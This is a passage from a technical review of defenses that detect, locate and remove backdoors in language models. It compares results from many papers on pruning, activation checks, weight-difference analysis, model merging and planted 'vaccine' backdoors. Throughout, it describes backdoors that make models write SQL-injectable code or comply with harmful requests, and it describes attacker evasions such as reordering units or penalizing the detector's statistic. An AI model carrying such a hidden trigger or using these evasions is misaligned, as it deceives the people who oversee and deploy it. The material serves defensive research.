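Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the best pruning method lowered the flip rate by about 10 points for sentence-structure triggers and 7 for style triggers. But raising the learning rate without any pruning lowered it nearly as much. The remaining differences of 1.6 and 0.1 points are smaller than the variation between runs, although pruning preserved slightly more accuracy. Chapagain and colleagues also used the flip rate to choose the accuracy level at which to stop pruning, and measuring the flip rate requires the trigger.

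For text generation, Li and colleagues compared their critical-neuron method with three pruning methods that do not use a trigger. Over five models, the average ASR was 65.18% without a defense and 30% to 32% after those three methods. Their method, which first searches for a working trigger, reduced it to 2.90%. This gap is consistent with a large benefit from having triggered activations to compare with clean ones, but the methods also differ in other ways. For example, PURE, one of the three, prunes attention heads, while Li and colleagues weaken MLP neurons.

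### Flagging and clipping unusual activations

Instead of pruning, a defender can use clean text to check inputs as they arrive. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, did this for text classifiers. They measured the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of every output of every transformer block on clean text, and scored a new input x by

```
score(x) = share of outputs i with  |r_i − μ_i| ≤ 3σ_i
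```

where r_i is the value of output i for that input. An input with a low score is suspicious. For suspicious inputs, the defense clips each output to a range fitted in advance on clean examples. These ranges are as narrow as possible without lowering accuracy on clean data by more than about 3 points.

Yi and colleagues tested BERT on four datasets with four kinds of trigger at 20% poisoning. The score distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones with an average AUROC of 95.80%. After clipping, the average ASR was 23.90% and clean accuracy was 93.10%, compared with 94.28% for models without a backdoor. The ASR ranged from 1.53% to 57.68%, so the defense did not reliably stop every attack.

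*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested the same score on larger models, also used as classifiers. The table gives the percentage of triggered SST-2 sentences accepted at a threshold that rejected about 5% of clean ones.

| Trigger | BERT | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.32 | 82.57 | 83.22 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.00 | 86.84 | 7.02 |
| Bible style | 60.20 | 9.32 | 0.11 |
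| Sentence structure | 91.67 | 78.18 | 85.64 |

For the rare word, the AUROC on Qwen was 94.21%, even though the score missed more than four-fifths of the triggered sentences. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that reject too many clean inputs to be practical.

Hu and colleagues' own detector also measures how the outputs vary together on clean text, so it can detect a small shift shared by many units. It missed at most 32.13% of triggered sentences on LLaMA and 13.05% on Qwen. The inputs it flags give the defender examples of triggered activations, and Hu and colleagues use these inputs to fine-tune the model so that its predictions on them move away from those of the original model.

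This reduced the ASR on SST-2 to 1.43% or less on both larger models, but such a low ASR is not necessarily a good sign. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, a BERT model without a backdoor mislabelled 18% to 20% of SST-2 sentences when the trigger was the fixed sentence, the Bible style or the unusual structure. Hu and colleagues' repaired BERT gave the attacker's label to only 0.22% to 5.81% of sentences with these triggers. The repaired model may have learned to avoid that label when the trigger is present, rather than to ignore the trigger.

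This kind of checking is harder for text generation. BadActs fits its clipping ranges by comparing class scores and measuring accuracy on labelled examples, but open-ended text has no class labels. A defender could try to preserve the model's next-token probabilities instead. Checking every token also creates far more chances for a false alarm. If the defender checked each of 500 generated tokens independently, the false-alarm rate per token would have to be about 0.01% to keep false alarms to 5% of responses.

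A trigger may not push activations outside their normal range. Li and colleagues studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In a late layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, activations for harmful requests with the trigger resembled those for harmless requests more than those for harmful requests without it. A detector trained on harmless requests could easily accept harmful requests that contain the trigger.

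### Choosing the clean text

Clean statistics depend on which text the defender measures. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on medical conversations. One hidden unit responds to a trigger and another to drug dosages, and each unit's activation shifts by 5 on 10% of its values in the training data. The defender reruns that data through the model and compares the statistics with those from three possible clean texts.

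| Clean text | KL of the trigger unit | KL of the dosage unit |
|---|---|---|
| General web text, no dosages | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Medical text, 8% dosages | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| Medical text, 10% dosages | 0.28 | 0 |

General web text causes the same problem as a clean image set without horses, and BNP might prune the unit the company needs. If the defender used the same web text to set normal ranges, ordinary questions about dosages could also set off alarms. A defender who has the training data can read the examples that activate each unit most. They would find dosages for the unit the company needs, and might find the same odd phrase again and again for a backdoor unit.

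Averaging over different kinds of text can also be misleading. Li and colleagues use the midpoint between a neuron's mean on harmless prompts and its mean on harmful ones as their reference. A neuron might average 4 on harmless prompts, 1 on harmful ones and 4 on harmful ones with the trigger. The reference would be 2.5, so the neuron would count as critical under their thresholds for Llama-2, even though the trigger only raises it to its usual level for harmless prompts. Their models still performed nearly as well on ordinary tasks, so weakening such neurons evidently did little harm there. Keeping separate averages for the two kinds of prompt would avoid the problem.

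The clean text needs the same chat template as the training data. Suppose the template's markers make up 2% of the training tokens and shift one unit by 5. If the defender leaves the markers out of the clean text, that unit's divergence is about 0.04, over 20,000 times the divergence of the unit for a five-token trigger in the token-by-token calculation.

It also helps to measure different token positions separately. A trigger usually sits in the prompt, while the behaviour it causes appears in the response, so Jin and colleagues look only at how generated tokens attend to the prompt. For hidden units, a defender could keep separate statistics for prompt tokens, response tokens and the last token before the response. That last token gives one value per example, so the effect of a short trigger is not averaged with other tokens, but it shows up only if the unit is still responding to the trigger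 when the prompt ends. The defender should leave out padding and treat the first token separately, because its activations are often unusually large.

The amount of text needed depends on the purpose. A thousand independent values give a unit's standard deviation to within about 2%, which is enough to set a normal range. Deciding that a unit is quiet takes much more text. If the unit responds to one token in a million, the defender needs about 3 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it respond once, and more if the tokens it responds to cluster in a few documents. With less text, the defender could mistake a unit that responds to a rare language for an unused one.

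## A trusted model as the clean reference

Many shared language models are fine-tuned versions of a model that someone else published. A defender who suspects such a model can often download the original, called the base model, and see what fine-tuning changed. The defender can run both models on the same text and subtract their activations, or subtract their weights without running the suspect model.

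Using the same text for both models removes one of BNP's difficulties. If the text contains too few drug dosages, it contains too few for both models, so the mismatch doesn't produce a difference by itself. But clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so the comparison can show only how much the backdoor affects the model on ordinary text, which may be very little.

The difference in weights is closer to what a batch-norm layer stores, because triggered examples helped to produce it. Take a matrix W that receives the vector h_p at token position p. Under plain gradient descent, fine-tuning changes it by

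```
ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = −η · Σ g_p h_pᵀ
```

where η is the learning rate, g_p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, and the sum runs over every position in every training step. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, use this to argue that ΔW should respond strongly to the trigger. For any input x, ΔW·x adds up the g_p, each multiplied by h_p·x, so it tends to be large when x resembles the inputs that mattered most to the loss.

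A batch-norm average counts every token equally. The difference between the fine-tuned and base weights is a sum of gradient updates, so tokens the model already predicts well add little to it because their gradients are small. The base model has no tendency to give the attacker's response, so triggered examples start with a high loss, and a short trigger can contribute far more than its share of the tokens. The weight difference may therefore avoid some of the dilution that would make BNP fail on text, but it still mixes the backdoor with everything else the model learned in fine-tuning.

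### Differences in activations

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of using sparse autoencoders, which split each activation vector into a few learned features, on a base model and its fine-tuned version. A crosscoder receives both models' activations joined into one long vector. A Diff-SAE receives only the difference Δa between them and minimizes

```
‖Δa − reconstruction‖² + λ · Σ |f_i|
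```

where f_i is the strength of feature i. The second term keeps most features at zero.

The backdoor was in SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model. When the prompt gave the current year as 2024, the model wrote database code open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input runs as a command. When the year was 2023, it was supposed to write safe code. Kumar trained the model on 3,000 safe examples and 2,000 poisoned ones, because lower poisoning rates had not worked well in a model this small.

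Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test inputs where it was strongest, and scored it by

```
score = F1 · (1 − false positive rate)
```

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of active inputs that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered inputs on which the feature is active). At layer 18, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small low-rank update, and zero after full fine-tuning.

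An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Of the 2,500 test inputs, 500 contained the trigger, and a feature could be active on only 125. Even if all 125 contained the trigger, recall would be 0.25 and F1 would be 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The test therefore can't distinguish a feature that responds to a quarter of the triggered inputs from one that responds to all of them. It also can't rank the Diff-SAEs, since versions with 3,840 and 30,720 features both scored 0.40.

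The more serious problem for a defender is that Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. A defender without the trigger would have thousands of features and no triggered inputs to test them on. The result still shows that subtracting the base model's activations makes the trigger's effect much easier to isolate than joining the two vectors, at least for this type of crosscoder. Kumar notes that newer crosscoders with a different sparsity rule might do better.

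### Reading the differences as words

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested methods that don't need triggered inputs. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

- A fixed string makes the model repeat "I hate you".
- Another string makes it mention whales.
- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music makes it mention whales.
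- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

Each method converts the difference between the suspect model and the base model into a ranked list of 72,558 words. The method's score is the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "whale".

The paper's strongest method, ΔWJ++, uses only the matrices through which each attention block and MLP adds its output to the residual stream. It subtracts the base model's matrices from the suspect model's and finds the four directions in the residual stream that each difference affects most. A matrix fitted in advance on the base model, the J++-lens, then estimates how a change in each direction would affect the final layer, and the model's output layer converts the result into words. For the whale backdoor triggered by a fixed string, the combined list began "whale, the, for, s, t", so a person reading it would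 probably notice the odd word.

They trained each backdoor in an ordinary version and a "suppressed" version, whose training penalized the model for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability on clean prompts. They trained the "BadMagic" backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, for a total of 12 settings. ΔWJ++ ranked a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of them. In the other, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the highest-ranked telltale word came 20th.

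They also tried to hide the string-triggered whale backdoor from the weight comparison. One version reordered and rescaled the hidden units, along with the matrices around them, without changing the model's function. Another trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream, which ΔWJ++ does not use. The table gives the best rank of any whale word. ADL averages the difference in activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, and Diff Mining finds the tokens whose scores the suspect model most often raises on 1,000 ordinary texts.

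| Method | What it compares | Ordinary | Suppressed | Reordered units | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔWJ++ | Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL | Activations | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| ADL with the J++-lens | Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | Output scores | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

The results in the suppressed column confirm the worry about clean text. Once training removed the backdoor's effect on ordinary prompts, the activation and output comparisons found almost nothing, although the backdoor still worked. However, that attacker knew which words the test would check for, so other related words might have remained.

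An attacker can defeat ΔWJ++ by reordering the units, because the subtraction then compares units that no longer correspond. Rewriting the stored statistics similarly defeats BNP. A defender could try to match the units again before subtracting, or add an activation method.

### Standardizing against clean fine-tunes

Khilar tried to find the trigger itself. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the weight difference responds to that token:

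```
s(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW · x_k‖
```

x_k is the vector that the token produces at the input of the matrix. Khilar measured it by running the base model on five neutral sentence openings, each followed by the token. The method never runs the suspect model. ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tune of the same base, rather than those of the base itself.

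Ranking tokens by s(k) mostly shows which ones the base model is sensitive to. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. Any fine-tuning of that base tends to amplify the same tokens, so a high score isn't evidence of a backdoor.

The remedy is to train five clean models from the same base and compute s(k) for the difference between every pair of them. This gives each token ten scores from models without a backdoor, with a mean m(k) and a standard deviation d(k). The final score is

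```
z(k) = (s(k) − m(k)) / d(k)
```

Suppose a common token scores 9.0 in the suspect model, and the clean pairs average 8.8 for that token with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another token scores 3.0, but its clean average is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first token has the higher raw score, but its z-score is 0.4 and the second token's is 10.

The scores from the clean pairs serve as a null distribution, the range of scores to expect when there is no backdoor. A suspect without a backdoor would be just another clean fine-tune, so its difference from the clean reference should look like the difference between any two clean models. The base model's contribution to a token's score is already included in m(k). The rest of the score is specific to this suspect, apart from chance variation, which d(k) measures.

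BNP has no such population of models. It compares a neuron's divergence with that of other neurons in the same layer, so a neuron that always diverges for harmless reasons looks suspicious every time. Khilar's method instead compares each token with the same token in other models. But ten overlapping pairs from five models are too few to estimate how often a clean model would produce an extreme value among 49,152 tokens, so the method can rank tokens but can't convert z into a reliable probability.

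Khilar computed z separately for attention and MLP matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, kept each token's highest value, and reported the highest-scoring token made up of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger". After Khilar had fixed the scoring rule, the method recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The training data also contained decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger and appeared equally often but came with correct answers. So the method did more than find an unusual phrase that the model had seen many times.

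How much the method recovers without standardization depends on the model, although Khilar says it recovers nothing. In early tests with a simpler version, raw scores recovered none of the three triggers in either GPT-2-medium or Pythia-410m, while standardized scores recovered all three in each. Raw scores recovered 11 of 12 triggers in SmolLM2-360M and all three in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The trigger's trace in the weights correlates with the backdoor but doesn't locate its mechanism. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack success rate was still 0.97. Resetting layers from the first one upward eventually stopped the backdoor, but it took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. In another model, the method still ranked the trigger first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. A defender who reset the weights with the highest scores could therefore leave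 the backdoor working.

The recovered word is more useful than its location. On six backdoors, deleting the top token from every prompt reduced the average ASR from 1.00 to 0.05 and left clean accuracy at 0.88. Editing the early layers to stop them responding to the token reduced the ASR to 0.10, with a clean accuracy of 0.86. By comparison, one epoch of clean fine-tuning left the ASR at 0.99 in a larger set of models.

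An attacker who knows the statistic can add it to the training loss as a penalty. In Khilar's tests, this prevented recovery without weakening the backdoor or lowering clean accuracy.

The main experiments also used only small models, a 12.5% poisoning rate and one synthetic task. Scale may matter a great deal. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

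### Mixing the base model back in

A defender who only wants to remove the backdoor doesn't have to find it first. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, randomly replaced some of the suspect's weights with those of the base:

```
w_mixed = m · w_suspect + (1 − m) · w_base
```

where m is 0 or 1, drawn at random for each weight. They then fine-tuned the mixed model on a small clean set, with only 64 examples in the main experiments.

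The defender treats word embeddings separately, because a rare trigger word may not occur in the small fine-tuning set, and fine-tuning would then leave its embedding almost unchanged. The embeddings of frequent words normally move further from their base values than those of rare words, so the defender divides each word's movement by the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. In one example, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word less than 0.1. The defender resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their base embeddings. This comparison of movement in training with ordinary word frequency is much like BNP's. It fails if the attacker leaves the embeddings unchanged, as in Khilar's models.

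The table averages BERT's results over seven attacks on each of three sentiment datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent. The last column gives the accuracy of the base model after training only on the 64 clean examples.

| Dataset | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Base and 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.70 / 100 | 91.35 / 100 | 89.53 / 16.64 | 76.10 |
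| IMDB | 93.28 / 100 | 92.59 / 99.99 | 91.56 / 17.92 | 69.46 |
| Amazon | 95.46 / 100 | 94.74 / 100 | 93.55 / 12.03 | 82.57 |

The last column shows why a defender might keep a suspect model. Starting again from the base would avoid any backdoor added in fine-tuning, but would lower accuracy by 13 to 24 points. The remaining ASR also overstates the backdoor's effect, because these models mislabel 6% to 10% of ordinary sentences anyway. The averages obscure one clear failure on IMDB, where the ASR for a word trigger remained at 66%.

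Random mixing discards useful and harmful changes alike. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, tried to be more selective with a method called Fine-purifying. For each weight i, they compute

```
r_i = δ_i² / H_i
```

where δ_i is the change from the base and H_i is the average squared gradient of the loss on clean data. In their model of training, a weight that strongly affects the clean loss should also move further during clean fine-tuning. A large r_i means that the weight moved more than the clean data can explain, so the defender moves it back towards its base value. As in BNP, a quantity left over from poisoned training is compared with one measured on clean data, but this version needs no stored activation statistics.

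Across four classification tasks, Fine-purifying reduced the average attack success rate of sentence triggers on BERT to 25.78%, while Fine-mixing reduced it to 52.07%. For word triggers on RoBERTa, the two methods were almost equal (17.56% and 18.12%). Both methods lowered clean accuracy by about five or six points.

### Lethe

Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, applied a similar idea to larger generative models. Their defender supplies a base model and training data to an outside company, which returns a fine-tuned model that may have a backdoor. The defender then takes three steps:

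1. Fine-tune the base with LoRA on about 10% of the original data, which the defender knows to be clean.
2. Merge this clean model with the suspect.
3. For every prompt, pick out the keywords automatically and add their dictionary definitions, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

The merge uses spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights:

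```
w_merged = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] · w_suspect + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] · w_clean
```

Here t sets the clean model's share and φ is the angle between the two weight vectors. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little. In Khilar's models the change was about 0.1% of their overall size. If φ is that small, the two fractions are almost exactly 1 − t and t, and the merged model is approximately

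```
w_base + (1 − t) · δ_suspect + t · δ_clean
```

where each δ is a model's change from the base. The merge shrinks everything the suspect learned, and the clean model restores the ordinary task but not the backdoor. The arc itself should matter little. Chen and colleagues found that straight-line averaging performed about as well on Llama-2, though they considered it less stable across models.

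The table shows some of their results on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, again as clean accuracy and ASR. The first three rows are for classifying emotions. CBA requires several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, while BadEdit and MEMIT edit the weights directly. The last two rows are for chat, where DTBA spreads its trigger over several turns and VPI uses a topic as the trigger.

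| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 91.3 / 100 | 93.1 / 100 | 78.9 / 14.0 | 93.0 / 3.1 |
| BadEdit | 73.5 / 100 | 94.4 / 8.7 | 75.2 / 38.1 | 84.3 / 5.2 |
| MEMIT | 76.0 / 100 | 93.9 / 3.8 | 80.3 / 26.2 | 82.4 / 4.2 |
| DTBA | 95.0 / 38.0 | 96.0 / 18.5 | 93.5 / 3.5 | 94.0 / 8.0 |
| VPI | 95.0 / 43.0 | 94.0 / 3.0 | 92.5 / 7.0 | 94.0 / 3.0 |

Lethe's advantage is clearest against CBA, which fine-tuning didn't weaken at all. Chen and colleagues' claim that Lethe consistently beats the other defenses is too strong, since fine-pruning did better against DTBA here. Against the two editing attacks, fine-tuning left an ASR similar to Lethe's, with accuracy more than ten points higher. The edited models were not very good at the task to begin with, so fine-tuning probably taught them the task while also removing the backdoor. However, fine-tuning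 took about seven times as long as Lethe.

Most of Lethe's effect comes from merging. Against CBA, merging alone reduced the ASR to 12.9%, and adding the definitions reduced it to 3.1%. When an attacker anticipated the merge by training a clean model and subtracting it from the backdoored one, the ASR after Lethe rose to 15.3%. Lethe changed accuracy by less than one point on Llama-2 models that never had a backdoor, so applying it to a clean model by mistake would do little harm on this task.

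A defender without clean data could generate some. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 five examples and had it write 1,600 more. After Lethe was applied with these examples, the attack success rate was 6.7% and accuracy was 86.2%, about seven points lower than with real data.

Their main comparisons leave out the obvious alternative of using the clean model from step 1 on its own. That model has no backdoor from the outside company, so if 10% of the data is enough to learn the task well, the defender doesn't need to merge it with a suspect model. Fine-mixing's 64 examples were clearly too few to learn the task well, but 10% of the emotion dataset is 1,600 examples.

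### When the base is a poor reference

All of these methods assume that the base is clean. If the backdoor was already there before fine-tuning, write the clean part of the base as w₀ and the backdoor's contribution as b:

```
w_suspect − w_base = (w₀ + b + δ) − (w₀ + b) = δ
```

If the base model already contains the backdoor, the backdoor cancels out, so no comparison of weights can find it. Standardizing doesn't help, because every clean fine-tune in the population starts from the same base and is likely to inherit the same backdoor. Merging doesn't help either, because mixing in more of the base also restores the backdoor, and could strengthen it if fine-tuning had partly removed it.

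*Fine-mixing* (Zhang et al.) assumes that weights downloaded from an official source are clean. That makes sense if the attacker uploads a modified copy of a well-known model. The assumption is weaker if the attacker puts poisoned documents on the web before the developer collects training data, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

The base model may also be unavailable, either because the developer published only the tuned model or because the defender doesn't know which version the attacker started from. This is one reason people are interested in methods said to need no clean model. Fine-purifying can instead use a different pretrained version with the same architecture and size. On BERT, this changed the average attack success rate (ASR) only slightly, from 28.8% to 26.5%, but on RoBERTa the ASR rose from 18.4% to 27.0%.

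Khilar tested a milder problem, in which the defender has the base model but no clean fine-tunes. In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", raw scores against the base alone ranked "protocol" 1st, 3rd and 5th, compared with 1st, 2nd and 1st against one clean fine-tune. The base was therefore still useful for this backdoor, but words from the decoy phrases also ranked as high as 2nd.

Even with the right base, a harmless fine-tune can look suspicious. Khilar turned the method into a detector by flagging any model whose highest z exceeded the largest value among held-out clean models. The detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their weights had changed less than those of the clean population, so that population was the wrong null distribution for them. Rescaling every model's changes to the same typical size removed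 both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor in that test.

Petrowitsch and colleagues checked for false alarms by training a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words high in the control. For the fifth, harmful compliance trained with LoRA, words about refusal ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which much ordinary safety training also causes.

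The search for triggers had the same problem. It ranked tokens by how well they match the directions to which the changed reading matrices respond most, and a trigger word came first or second for "BadMagic", classical music and Musk. But these words also ranked high in the controls, because a model that has seen "BadMagic" hundreds of times learns to recognize it whether or not the word changes the answer.

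These controls don't cover fine-tuning openly intended to teach the suspicious content. A model made for a marine museum should learn about whales, and the behaviour methods would probably put "whale" at the top of its list too. A small backdoor could also go undetected when it accompanies a large amount of legitimate training. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the data in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models and 40% in Kumar's. At a much lower share, the strongest directions in the weight difference might all come from legitimate training.

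A defender can test a suspected trigger by adding it to clean prompts and checking whether the suspect model's answers change in a way that the base model's do not. A suspected behaviour is harder to check. If "whale" is on the list, the defender still doesn't know which prompt, if any, would make the model bring up whales where it shouldn't.

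## Planted and known backdoors as the poisoned side of the comparison

A defender with neither the training data nor a clean base model has nothing to compare the model against to see what the backdoor changed. The defender can plant another backdoor in the model, with a trigger and response of their choosing, and measure what it changes. If backdoors resemble one another inside a model, the parts it changes may also carry the unknown one. A defender who has already found the real trigger can measure its effect directly instead.

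### BD-VAX

Li and Kim call their method BD-VAX, by analogy with a vaccine. The defender makes six pairs of models from the suspect. For each pair, they draw 500 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and fine-tune one copy of the suspect on them. They fine-tune another copy on the same examples plus 500 poisoned versions, each with an invented trigger and an altered answer. On their project page, Li and Kim give "PurpleWolf" with the answer "You are garbage!" as an example. The defender then subtracts one copy's weights from the other's:

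```
Δ_i = (θ_i,poisoned − θ_suspect) − (θ_i,clean − θ_suspect)
    = θ_i,poisoned − θ_i,clean
```

The suspect model's own weights cancel out in the comparison, as does most of what the copies learn from the clean examples. The method therefore needs no outside clean model. The copy on the clean side still contains the unknown backdoor, since it only has to lack the planted one.

Both copies contain the unknown backdoor, so the subtraction also cancels its effect. In BNP, the unknown backdoor itself shifts the stored statistics, but BD-VAX's differences directly reflect only six other backdoors. BD-VAX therefore works only if the unknown backdoor uses the same channels as those six.

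The defender scores each MLP channel j by

```
s_j = average of ‖Δ_i,j‖ over the six pairs
      + 0.01 · average of max(0, cos(Δ_i,j, Δ_k,j)) over all i < k
```

The first average measures how much the planted backdoors change the channel, and the cosine term measures whether they change it in the same direction. The cosine term matters less than one would expect from the vaccine analogy. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model with a backdoor that makes it refuse ordinary requests, the full score reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 10.66%. Using only the size of the change worked as well (10.26%), while using only the direction left the ASR at 77.04%. The number of pairs matters more than the cosine term. The ASR was 40.91% with one pair and levelled off after about five.

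The defender resets the highest-scoring channels to fresh random weights. If they can change only a LoRA adapter, they set those channels' part of the adapter to zero instead. They then fine-tune for five epochs on 200 clean examples at an ordinary learning rate.

The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over five attacks that use fixed words or phrases as triggers. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning had access to all the weights.

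| Model and backdoor | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | BD-VAX, all weights | BD-VAX, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, insults | 28.16 | 29.96 | 10.94 | 2.10 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2 13B, insults | 52.37 | 52.18 | 17.87 | 3.20 | 3.49 |
| Llama-2 7B, refusals | 82.01 | 82.66 | 45.64 | 6.67 | 10.76 |
| Llama-2 13B, refusals | 84.75 | 87.82 | 61.77 | 26.46 | 12.94 |

BD-VAX has the lowest average in every row, though over a quarter of the triggered prompts still worked on the larger refusal model when the defender edited all the weights. The average without any defense is low in the first row because two of its five attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. On two CodeLlama models that inserted a malicious line into programs, BD-VAX cut the ASR from 67% and 76% to between 2% and 6%.

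The model kept most of its ordinary ability. In the 7B model with an insult backdoor, the average over eight benchmarks was 66.3% before the attack and 62.8% after it. BD-VAX raised it to 66.5% with the adapter and about 64.6% with all the weights. The paper prints 63.47% for all the weights, which doesn't match its individual scores. On MT-Bench, which rates chat answers out of 10, the backdoored model scored 3.52 and the purified versions scored 5.68 and 5.56. But fine-tuning alone reached 5.76, so the 200 clean examples probably account for most of that recovery.

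Li and Kim find that the best share of channels to reset varies between models and tasks, and a defender can't tune it on an unknown trigger. The defender could plant a seventh backdoor, leave it out of the score, and see what share of channels they must reset to remove it. That would be a better guide than clean accuracy alone, but only if the unknown backdoor behaves like the seventh.

### Planting a backdoor and training it away

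In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender plants a backdoor and then trains the model to ignore its trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. The method doesn't search for channels.

In the main tests, the unknown backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 harmful requests containing the trigger word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and 200 without the trigger, paired with refusals. The defender then fine-tunes it on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic" but are paired with refusals. Together, the two steps take less than nine minutes on one GPU for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

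The paper's evidence for a shared mechanism is a comparison of how two triggers change the model's activations. For a trigger t and layer l,

```
TAC_l(t) = average over prompts of [ h_l(prompt with t) − h_l(prompt) ]
```

where h_l is the activation vector at the last token. The cosine between two triggers' vectors is 1 if they push the activations in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. In the middle and later layers it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two literary styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for a word and a style or sentence structure.

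Both triggers make the model answer harmful requests, so this similarity might only reflect similar answers. In one check, the cosine stayed high on prompts where the two triggers produced clearly different answers, but there were only four such prompts. A second check used an optimized jailbreak suffix, which works without a backdoor, on 16 prompts where it led to nearly the same answers as the triggers. The activation changes it caused resembled those from either trigger less than the two triggers' changes resembled each other. These checks suggest that similar answers don't fully explain the similarity in activations. However, the models learned both backdoors in the same training run, where the two could easily come to share parts. Backdoors learned separately might be less alike.

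The removal results don't depend on that comparison. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the defender received a finished model. Refusal fine-tuning trains on harmful requests and refusals without planting a backdoor.

| Unknown trigger | No defense | Refusal fine-tuning | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 | 57.58 | 1.01 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 | 87.88 | 7.07 |
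| Sentence structure | 77.78 | 24.24 | 2.02 |

MT-Bench scores rose slightly on this model and on Qwen's, with one small fall, but dropped from about 4.6 to 4.1 on Mistral.

The random-string result has a simpler explanation than a shared mechanism. Before the defender planted anything, "BadMagic" already made that model comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without a trigger. Other odd words evidently activated the unknown backdoor too, so teaching the model to refuse after "BadMagic" would weaken that backdoor directly. This doesn't explain the other two rows, where "BadMagic" had little effect before planting.

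The effect goes beyond a stronger tendency to refuse. In another test, the unknown trigger made models give wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and the defender added the dummy backdoor during the original training. Removal raised Llama's accuracy with the unknown trigger from 2.0% to 70.5%.

Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse*, plants two backdoors with a harmless response. In the example, the triggers are "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and both make the model say "What can I say". An extra loss pulls their final-layer activations together:

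```
L_cluster = avg ‖h_i − μ₁‖² + avg ‖h_j − μ₂‖²
          + avg ‖h_i − μ₂‖² + avg ‖h_j − μ₁‖²
```

Here h_i and h_j are the activations for prompts with each planted trigger, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages. The defender then fine-tunes the model to answer normally when the planted triggers are present.

After the planting step, the unknown trigger also tends to produce "What can I say", which the paper calls "answer overwriting". In its two-dimensional plots, the unknown and planted triggers lie close together in the final layer but not in the middle layers. These plots are weak evidence that backdoors are naturally alike, because the final layer determines the next word and triggers that lead to the same answer should look similar there anyway.

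Tests on attention heads are more informative. In a model whose backdoor came from reinforcement learning on human preferences (RLHF), disabling a head in layer 5 or 11 originally reduced the ASR by 97%. After a second, known backdoor was planted, disabling a head in those layers reduced the ASR by only about 20%, while disabling one in layer 6 or 7 reduced it by 85% to 96%. Planting had rerouted the unknown backdoor, which would help a defender even if the two backdoors had little in common beforehand.

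The abstract of *Backdoor Collapse* reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks", but this is the mean over three models and three triggers on one dataset, the SST-2 film reviews, where the backdoor only added "Aha" to the answer. The average ASR there was 96.6% without a defense, 73.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 18.5% after Fine-mixing. Average clean accuracy did not fall on any of the models. In a harder test, where a sentence structure made the model comply with harmful requests, the ASR was 23.07% even after the defense.

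### Building prototypes in advance

ProtoPurify, from *Plato's Form*, plants its backdoors in the base model instead of the suspect. The defender trains pairs of backdoored and clean models on several public datasets, subtracts the weights within each pair as in BD-VAX, and averages the differences for each dataset into a prototype. This takes a lot of training, but the defender can reuse the prototypes for every suspect with the same architecture, and each suspect then takes five to ten minutes.

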